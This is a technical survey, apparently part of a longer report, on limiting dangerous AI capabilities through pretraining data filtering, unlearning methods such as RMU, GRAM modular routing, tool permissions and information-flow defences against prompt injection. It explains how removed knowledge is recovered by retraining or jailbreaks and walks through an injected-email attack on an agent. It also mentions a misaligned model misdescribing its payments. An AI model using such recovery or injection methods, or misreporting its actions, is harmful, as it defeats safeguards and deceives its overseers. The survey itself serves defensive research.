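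The same weakness can be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could connect the filtered model to a database of dual-use research only when the user is a verified scientist.

### Rebuilding knowledge from harmless facts

A model might also work out what the filter removed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis, although neither subject is a problem on its own.

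The protein models provide some evidence that related data can only partly substitute for the data removed. The filtered models had never seen viral proteins, but they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in them as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

This is generalisation from data, and deliberate reasoning could go further. How much further probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce the surprising result of a particular laboratory experiment from a textbook, so a model that wasn't trained on the paper reporting it would have to find that paper or repeat the experiment. A procedure that follows from ordinary chemistry is easier to reconstruct. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered single questions and had no training as assistants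 or agents, so their results are weak evidence about a frontier model that can reason at length.

### The price of a mistake

A company can fix a gap in its input filter by retraining the classifier, but if it discovers a gap in its data filter, the model has already learned the knowledge, and removing it cleanly means pretraining again. One run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. At the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $62,000 for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

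The cost of training also makes filters hard to tune, because each new threshold requires training a new model. Developers can experiment on small models first. This is more reasonable because Rathi and Radford found that the effects of filtering changed predictably with model size.

Removing too much knowledge is easier to fix than removing too little. The developer can restore harmless knowledge with some further training, just as an attacker can restore dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores another option, which is to control access by building the model so that parts of it can be removed later. But retraining an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

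### Is removal futile?

The experiments partly support the objection that knowledge is too interconnected to remove. Filtering harmed closely related subjects but had little effect on others. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the error by 1.27 units on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. The objection becomes stronger as the filter targets a wider range of knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use science would severely degrade a model's usefulness, and these experiments don't contradict that.

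Some also argue that filtering is futile because attackers can put the knowledge back for less than $100 of computing time. The usual reply is that raising an attacker's costs is worthwhile even if a determined attacker can pay them, and computing time is only one of those costs. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggests that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate may be too high for this subject, since the $200,000 also paid for the test questions and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

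An attacker also needs to know how to train a model, and many people don't. But once one person has restored the missing knowledge and published the model, everyone else can download it for free. Filtering therefore protects better against a novice working alone than against an organised group, and the protection may not last.

I find the reply convincing as a reason to filter, mainly because filtering is so cheap.

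Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data takes less than 1% of the training computation and can force an attacker to use data, skill and some money rather than just a clever prompt. But filtering is a poor reason to release a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, because needing $100 and a set of papers would not stop a serious attacker.

### Open-weight models and narrow subjects

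Data filtering matters most for open-weight models, because their users can delete any external filter. Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI stated in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Maiwald and colleagues note that the makers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. But outsiders can rarely check how well such filters work. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

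A filtered model still has to respond sensibly to questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing knowledge can make alignment training easier or harder, depending on the filtering method.

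Filtering suits narrow factual subjects because the facts come from a small share of the documents. It seems to work much less well on behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* tested another team's model, which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The paper suggests that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

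Programming is a poor target for another reason. The skills that let a model find and fix a flaw in software also help it exploit one, and the model learns them from code and discussion throughout the training data. A developer could leave out descriptions of particular attacks, but a good programmer could work out many of them. Few customers would want a model that couldn't program at all.

Chen and colleagues also propose filtering to reduce misalignment, by leaving out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. A model might then know less about how to do these things, which fits the evidence on factual knowledge. The researchers hope it would also be less inclined to try, but filtering has a weaker record of changing a model's dispositions than of limiting its knowledge.

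## Removing or isolating knowledge inside the model

Data filtering can't remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. The developer can try unlearning, which is further training that aims to erase that knowledge. Alternatively, a developer can isolate dangerous knowledge in one part of the model during pretraining and delete that part afterwards.

### Forgetting some things and keeping the rest

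Unlearning first attracted interest because privacy laws might require a company to remove one person's data from a trained model. Removing a whole subject is harder. Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *Position* that the developer has only a small sample of the material but wants the model to forget everything like it, which makes success difficult even to define.

This sample is called the forget set. A second collection, the retain set, represents what the model should still know. Training minimises a combined objective:

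Loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model loses its knowledge of the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model processes the retain set differently or performs worse on it, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. In gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, the forget loss is the ordinary prediction error with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the dangerous text. Without a retain loss, training could lower the forget loss by destroying the model's ability to write at all.

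### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its predictions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with WMDP, the test whose biology questions *Deep Ignorance* later used. In the paper's conference version, the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. So that researchers can publish the test safely, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or is a component of truly hazardous knowledge.

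Before training, the developer picks one layer of the network and draws a random direction *u*, a list of numbers with a total length of 1. It stays the same throughout. The two losses are then averages over all tokens *t* in the forget set and the retain set respectively:

Forget loss = average of ‖*M*_new(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

Retain loss = average of ‖*M*_new(*t*) − *M*_old(*t*)‖²

*M*_old(*t*) and *M*_new(*t*) are the layer's activations in the original model and in the model being trained. The notation ‖·‖² denotes squared distance, and *c* sets the size of the target activations.

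Suppose the layer produced only two numbers per token, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10. The target for every token of virology text would be (6, 8). A virology token with activations (1, 2) would contribute (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the forget loss, and training would push it towards the target regardless of its meaning. If this also moved a harmless token from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), the retain loss would be 0.25, and weighting it by α = 1,000 would add 250 to the total loss. Training therefore favours changes that alter the activations for virology text and leave those for other text nearly unchanged.

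*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports a search over settings for Llama 3 8B in which most combinations either had no effect or significantly damaged the model's usefulness. The search ended with α = 1,000.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that RMU works because the later layers have trouble processing such large activations. They found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. Their forget set consisted of documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the biology papers that the WMDP questions were based on. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, since training on related text could make the model relearn the forgotten material.

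The table shows scores before and after RMU. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that lowered the biology score most, to 43.8%, also cut the MMLU score to 51.2%.

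RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but the loss was larger in subjects close to its target, because it also removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

The researchers also checked for remaining knowledge that the scores might not reflect. Linear probes trained on the altered models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that got answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps produced gibberish from the altered model after 2,500 steps, though the researchers tried this on only two questions.

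### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, like RMU, uses two sets of text to alter activations, but it is meant to disrupt the model when it begins to produce harmful content. RMU pushes activations on dangerous text toward a fixed random target, whereas representation rerouting, the best-known form of circuit breaking, pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction. A retain loss holds activations steady on harmless text. Once the activations on harmful text no longer resemble the originals, the model can't continue its harmful answer coherently.

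Developers can apply circuit breaking to any harmful behaviour for which they have enough examples, including behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing threats. But the training objective doesn't require the model to lose the underlying knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which suggests that much of the knowledge remains.

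### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that scores 25% on a four-choice test may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to use it in its answers. There is some reason to suspect that models treated with RMU still have the knowledge, because RMU scrambles the signal at one layer and doesn't change the later ones. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches this conclusion.

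Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which the year was 1949 and all the training data said so. If a model has truly unlearned the year, its weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols:

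*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the original weights, and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much we learn about one quantity from knowing another.

Nobody can calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They unlearn a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. If the facts are gone, relearning the year of one event can't reveal the year of another. If the score on the held-out facts jumps, the model must still have contained them, and the retraining only made them accessible again.

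This improves on a common test that counts how many training steps a model needs to relearn a subject. The count has no clear baseline, because fast relearning could mean that the knowledge was still in the model or that the subject is easy to learn.

### The tests of 2024

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three methods: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. For each set of facts they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They report a recovery rate:

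Recovery rate = score of the unlearned model after retraining / score of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, whether the facts were historical years, general knowledge from MMLU or a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The historical years came back even when the researchers made RMU so aggressive that it ruined performance on the retain set, so the need to preserve other abilities does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

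The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because both scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, 88% recovery would mean a score of 52.8%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the unlearned model would have regained 27.8 of 35 points, or 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

When the researchers instead taught the model new facts, random birthdays for invented people, and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Tests that teach a model new facts in order to erase them may therefore overstate how well an unlearning method works. As a check on the procedure, a model that had never seen the birthdays was also retrained. It reached at most 31.2%, so the retraining itself did not reveal the answers.

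The result also weakens the evidence from probes. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in RMU models and that these models resist many automated attacks, yet people have jailbroken them by hand. A probe detects only what appears in the activations, and the weights can contain knowledge that doesn't appear there.

Łucki and colleagues also tested unlearning in 2024, using less additional training, and found the same weakness. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* cites both studies for the finding that a few examples can rapidly restore unlearned capabilities.

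A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the retraining test without removing anything. The test also doesn't work for skills, because practising some programming problems helps with others. A rise in the score after retraining therefore wouldn't show that the skill had survived.

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing the knowledge, only making it hard enough to reach. This matters for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since outsiders can't retrain it unless the company offers that as a service. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind and suggested that a provider could apply unlearning after a customer's own training. But a developer who takes this approach has to show that the knowledge really is hard to reach, and the hand-made jailbreaks of RMU are a reason to doubt that. With an open-weight model, the danger is that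 outsiders will retrain it to recover the knowledge, and the 2024 results count heavily against relying on unlearning alone.

### Newer methods and newer tests

Much later work has tried to make forgetting more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU-style methods for disturbing activations indiscriminately, which causes problems where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap, and proposes a more selective method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that beat RMU on two models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores.

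These results show real improvements in what a model keeps. They are weaker evidence of removal, because the WMDP comparisons in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still measure forgetting by accuracy on questions. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares thirteen methods, methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running. They preserve general ability, but the knowledge may remain intact in the weights.

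Some researchers have instead tried to make knowledge removal withstand retraining. One approach simulates an attacker during training, so that the model still lacks the knowledge after someone tries to restore it. Siddiqui and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and protects only against attackers like the simulated one. Small changes to an attack's settings can defeat the protection. Deeb and Roger found a similar weakness in another method designed to resist further training. After they searched more widely for good training settings, the protected model did as well as the original.

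*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) studies a problem similar to the one in Deeb and Roger's test. It divides WMDP into four parts, retrains models on some of them, and measures how much knowledge of the others returns, comparing ordinary RMU with a layered version.

The tests have also become broader. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) covers eight methods, including circuit breaking, on three families of models. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another LessWrong post, intervening on the activations raised WMDP biology scores for four of six methods, in one case closing 64% of the gap to the original model. The other two methods showed no confirmed recovery. They may remove more knowledge, or the test may not have suited them.

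### Routing what the model learns

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge through the whole network. Each batch of text produces a gradient, which gives how much and in which direction to adjust every parameter to reduce the prediction error. The training program makes all these adjustments, so what the model learns about viruses gets mixed up with what it learns about grammar.

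Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses labels on the training text to control which parameters the text can update. Text labelled "virology" updates a reserved set of parameters, and other text updates the rest. After training, the developer deletes the reserved set. Anthropic's selective gradient masking, from a 2025 study by Shilov and colleagues, builds on this idea by blocking part of the gradient. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that Anthropic's earlier work showed that dual-use knowledge can be confined to a removable part of the weights.

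In July 2026 researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic extended the approach to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). A standard language model has a block in each layer, called an MLP, that transforms the activations of one token at a time. GRAM adds a much smaller MLP beside it for each dual-use subject. The outputs simply add up:

*h*_out = *E*_1(*h*_in) + *m*_2 · *E*_2(*h*_in) + … + *m_N* · *E_N*(*h*_in)

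*E*_1 is the large general block, which always runs. *E*_2 to *E*_N are the subject modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects, one trained model has 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

The label on each batch determines which parts run and which parts learn:

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The general network, and sometimes one random module | Every part that ran |
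| Virology | The general network and the virology module | The virology module always, the general network sometimes |
| No label | Everything | Everything |

Each "sometimes" is a probability that the developer sets. Anthropic's post describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiments they still learned from 30% or 50% of those batches. These rates are a compromise between isolation and overall performance. In tests on a small model, never letting the general weights learn from dual-use text gave the strongest isolation but made the model somewhat worse at everything else. Overall performance was best when they always learned from it, but the dual-use knowledge then largely remained after the developer switched the module off.

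Running a random module on some of the general text trains the general network to work with or without modules. When modules never ran on general text, general performance dropped whenever one was on. Running one on all the general text made the network depend on modules and perform badly without them.

### The compute ratio

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* measures how well a model predicts text on each subject. The usual measure is the loss, or prediction error, but the same difference in loss can mean very different things on different subjects, so the paper converts each loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it.

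The researchers first train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit a curve to the results:

*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*_0)^(−*a*)

*s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*_0 and *a* are constants for that subject. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline would reach any given loss. The compute ratio is then:

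Compute ratio = steps the baseline needs to match the model's loss / steps the baseline needs to match its own final loss

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the fully trained baseline. A ratio of 0.6 means that it does as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training.

A ratio of 60% doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the knowledge, because loss falls slowly late in training and a small difference in loss can produce a large difference in the ratio. If *A* = 10, *a* = 0.1 and *s*_0 = 0, the loss is 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 after 10,000, so a 7% increase in loss halves the ratio. A model trained without any virology also gets a fairly high ratio on virology papers, because most of the text is ordinary English. The right baseline is therefore the ratio of a model trained on filtered data.

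### Children's stories

The first experiment used 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, got their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives:

- **Data filtering.** They trained five separate models, one on the general stories alone and four that each added one of the special topics.
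- **Unlearning.** They trained on everything and then used a method called MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the unwanted topics.
- **Adapters.** They trained on general stories first, froze the model, and then trained a small removable add-on for each topic.

To test recovery, they trained each model for 75 more steps on 128 samples from each removed topic. The table gives average compute ratios. In the last two columns, lower is better.

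| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores were within 0.02 of data filtering's in every column, and it needed one training run instead of five. Unlearning initially removed less knowledge, and further training returned the unlearned model almost to the baseline. The adapters had the lowest scores on removed topics but were clearly worse on general stories.

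In one example, GRAM continued a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside. With the alien module on, Samuel met a small glowing alien. With it off, the story still made sense, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The separation also held when the researchers increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, although the removed topics became somewhat easier to predict. The total amount of special-topic text stayed the same, so each module had less to learn from.

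### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The second experiment was closer to a real use. Its model had 800 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the dual-use papers, so that the model couldn't score well on virology just by recognising the layout of a paper.

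GRAM's results were again close to those of data filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, and it resisted recovery of the removed knowledge about as well. MaxEnt performed worst, because further training reversed most of its effect. The comparison is good evidence against MaxEnt but weaker evidence about unlearning in general, because it didn't include RMU or circuit breaking.

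The adapters also matched data filtering this time, so it is unclear whether GRAM is worth the trouble. Its clearest advantage over the adapters appeared when several subjects were turned on at once. GRAM performed about as well with all four modules on as with one, even though it had never trained with all four on together, while the adapters generally interfered with one another.

GRAM also works better when labels are missing. In a separate test on models with 400 million parameters, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Data filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, so those models learned much of the dual-use material and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM scored 0.60, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering).

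The suggested explanation is absorption. Once labelled text has made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too, because the module already handles the subject. The researchers haven't confirmed this directly. If it is right, GRAM could partly solve the problem of documents that a data filter misses. But the test removed labels regardless of content, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the documents least like its training examples, which may also be the ones a module is least likely to absorb.

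### Larger models

The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. Results changed with size in similar ways for GRAM, the adapters and data filtering. Performance on general text and on retained virology stayed fairly close to the baseline, while the gap on removed subjects widened as the models grew, in line with other studies of data filtering. The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which it can learn from any text, while a large one has more capacity to learn facts that appear only in specialist papers.

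The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology when the module was on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, so it is not evidence that GRAM improves with scale. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so we can't tell how much results at those sizes would vary between runs.

Larger models also resisted recovery better, but partly because of how the researchers set up the test. The simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens of text on each removed subject, which was about 22% of the original training text on that subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker trying to restore a larger model may well be able to collect more text than that.

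### What GRAM still has to prove

The recovery budget was also small in absolute terms. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many. The results therefore support the claim that, under a light attack, GRAM is about as hard to undo as filtering, but how the two compare under a heavy attack is an open question.

All the main results measure next-token prediction. This usually tracks performance on real tasks, but nobody has tested whether a GRAM model with its virology module off gives a novice less help in a laboratory. The models also did not go through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training updates the weights again, which could strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the general network.

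Some knowledge may not separate from the rest of what a model knows. Programming, for example, is as poor a target for GRAM as it is for data filtering, because the GRAM module would contain little worth deleting.

Where the separation works, a developer could delete the modules before releasing an open-weight model, or keep them and switch them on only for approved users. With the second option, the modules stay on the developer's servers, so someone who stole the complete model would get them too. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will.

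## Restricting tools, permissions and network access

Keeping knowledge out of a model does little to prevent harm that takes only ordinary skills, such as deleting a file or paying the wrong person. But a model needs a tool to do either, and the people who deploy it decide which tools it gets and which inputs each tool accepts.

### From a proposed call to an action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary programs that search a mailbox, for example, or make a bank transfer. The model's input includes a description of each tool, and the model uses one by writing a request in a set format:

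pay(order = 1042, amount = 420)

At this point the tool has not run. A surrounding program recognises the call's format, picks out the tool's name and arguments, and decides whether to run the call. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the surrounding program always decides whether to run a call.

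That program can therefore enforce a limit regardless of why the model makes the call. *Position* contrasts such limits with system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts at the start of a model's input), which are easy to bypass and guarantee nothing.

The program that checks a model's actions can only limit those that pass through it, and it must be able to determine what they will do. This is difficult when a tool runs any command the model writes, because permission to use that tool allows thousands of different actions, and no simple rule can predict what every command will do.

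### Limits on individual tools

The simplest restriction is an allowlist, a list of the only tools an agent may use. It is safer than a list of forbidden tools because a tool the developer forgot about stays unavailable.

A developer can also restrict the arguments an agent passes to a tool. A messaging tool might accept only addresses inside the company, and a payment tool might enforce a total spending cap like the one that limited the invoice agent's losses to $500. Read-only access stops an agent from changing data but doesn't keep the data secret, since an agent that can read a customer list may be able to send it elsewhere with another tool.

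Most tools need a credential, such as a password or an access key. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless, but an agent can still misuse the credential while the job is running. The Frontier Model Forum also lists limits on how often a model may call a service and how long it may work alone, as well as database access that depends on the user's own authorisation. Under that last rule, an agent working for a junior clerk who isn't authorised to see the payroll can't read it, even if the software has access.

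### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. A small company might apply it to an agent that reads suppliers' emailed invoices, pays those that match an order, and reports to the bookkeeper.

An agent given the owner's email password and bank login could start work the same day, but it could also read the owner's private emails, add new payees and empty the account. The table compares this arrangement with one that gives the agent only the access the job needs.

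| Part of the job | Convenient permission | Sufficient permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | The owner's whole mailbox | Read-only access to one folder |
| Checking orders | Full use of the accounting program | Read-only access to open orders |
| Paying | The company's bank login | A tool that takes an order number and an amount |
| Reporting | Email to anyone | Messages to the bookkeeper |
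| Logging in | A permanent password | A key that expires after each day's run |

Most of the protection comes from the design of the payment tool. It looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's records, rejects any amount above the value of the order, and marks the order as paid so that nobody can bill for it twice.

In a common fraud, someone poses as a supplier and emails to announce a new bank account. The agent may well believe the email, but the payment tool has no field for an account number, so the money still goes to the real supplier. If a supplier really changes banks, a person has to update the records.

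The agent could still pay for goods that never arrived, or pay an inflated invoice that stays within the value of the order. Invoices without an order go to a person, which makes the agent less useful.

The company can set such narrow permissions because it knows in advance exactly what the job involves. Nobody can list every file and command that a coding agent will need to fix an unfamiliar bug, so its permissions have to be much broader.

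### Sandboxes and network limits

An agent that writes and runs code needs a limit on what the code can reach. A sandbox usually provides this by running the code on a separate virtual computer that doesn't contain the user's files or passwords, so the agent can delete everything on it without affecting the user's files.

Network access is harder to get right. An agent with no connection can't send anything out, but it also can't install software or read documentation. Developers often compromise by allowing a few approved addresses, or by sending all traffic through an intermediate service that fetches things for the agent. With an intermediate service, the agent can do anything it can get that service to do. If the service can contact the whole internet, a flaw in it may give the agent access to the whole internet too, even when the sandbox can contact only that service.

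Even a sound sandbox permits whatever the task requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker who can influence the agent may get it to send confidential data in a plausible message, and the network rules will let the message through because they allow email.

### Asking a person

If no simple rule can decide whether to allow an action, the program can pause and ask a person. This works best when the questions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each action. That takes 33 minutes a day, and the person should reject about one action every five days. After several hundred harmless requests, many people would stop reading them.

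Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and warn that attackers can also talk people into approving actions. The company in the example could avoid most of the problem by asking the bookkeeper only about invoices that don't match an order. It should also show the bookkeeper the payee and amount taken directly from the call, because a deceived or misaligned model might describe the payment wrongly.

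Another model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an optional "auto-review" mode in Codex, the company's coding product, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. The system then blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. A reviewing model avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it has the same weaknesses as any other classifier.

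### When the permitted tools are enough for an attack

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read during a task. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so the agent may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from its user.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. The agent needs to read and send email for the legitimate task, so removing either permission would prevent it from doing the task.

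An input filter might fail to recognise the malicious email. With information-flow control, the surrounding program tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. It uses this record to decide which tool calls to allow, so no one has to recognise an attack.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa and colleagues describe a system in which every piece of data has a label with two parts. The first part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. The second lists the people allowed to read it.

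When the program combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, it works out the new label from the old ones:

Trust(*x*, *y*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

Readers(*x*, *y*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an invoice, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the order, only Ben and Carla may read a summary based on both. If the invoice came from outside the company, the summary is also untrusted.

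Nobody can say exactly which parts of its input a language model used to write a given sentence. As a precaution, the program gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the conversation so far.

Before each call, the program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted.
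- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The secrecy rule alone doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the agent, but it limits what the attacker can gain because the data can go only to its listed readers. The trust rule alone would let a user deliberately share confidential data but would prevent an outsider's email from causing the same disclosure.

Once the agent has read a single untrusted email, the cautious labelling marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the trust rule blocks every payment from then on. One remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced an answer and generate the answer again using only those. Costa and colleagues cite a 2024 method that does this, but *Position* warns that the estimate can take more computation than generating the answer. The estimate can also be wrong, which would weaken the guarantee.

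### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A better remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main conversation. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed using one model to plan and call tools without ever reading untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, to read it. An attacker's instructions then reach only the model that can't act on them.

Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs information from an untrusted document, such as the amount on an invoice, the isolated model extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a tagged variable.

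Separating the models protects the plan but not the data that flows through it. An attacker who can't add a payment to the plan might still change the amount or the payee. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers, and a policy checks the tags on every argument before allowing a tool call.

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, uses similar parts but plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing the result would make the conversation less trusted or more secret. The planner receives the variable's name and can pass it to other tools. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, with the answer limited to a restricted form such as yes or no.

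A FIDES-style version of the invoice agent might work as follows:

1. The planner fetches an invoice and receives only the name of a variable, #invoice_1.
2. It takes order 1042 from the company's trusted list and has the isolated model answer whether #invoice_1 is a bill for that order.
3. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the amount into another variable, #amount_1.
4. The planner calls pay(order = 1042, amount = #amount_1).

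The policy could allow an untrusted amount here because the payment tool checks it against the order, and the order number comes from a trusted list. The only untrusted information that reaches the planner is a yes or no, which is one bit, too little to contain an attacker's instructions.

A one-bit answer can still be enough for an attacker, who would need only a yes to a question such as "Is this invoice genuine?" Together, 20 yes-or-no answers can also distinguish about a million possibilities. A developer has to consider what each answer permits as well as how short it is.

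Later work has tried to make CaMeL's plans easier to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python, such as variables that can change type while a program runs, prevent strong guarantees about where data goes. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before any payment. The aim is to check a plan against such rules before running it.

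### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) environments. They paired the attacker goals with the tasks in the same environment. The planners ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

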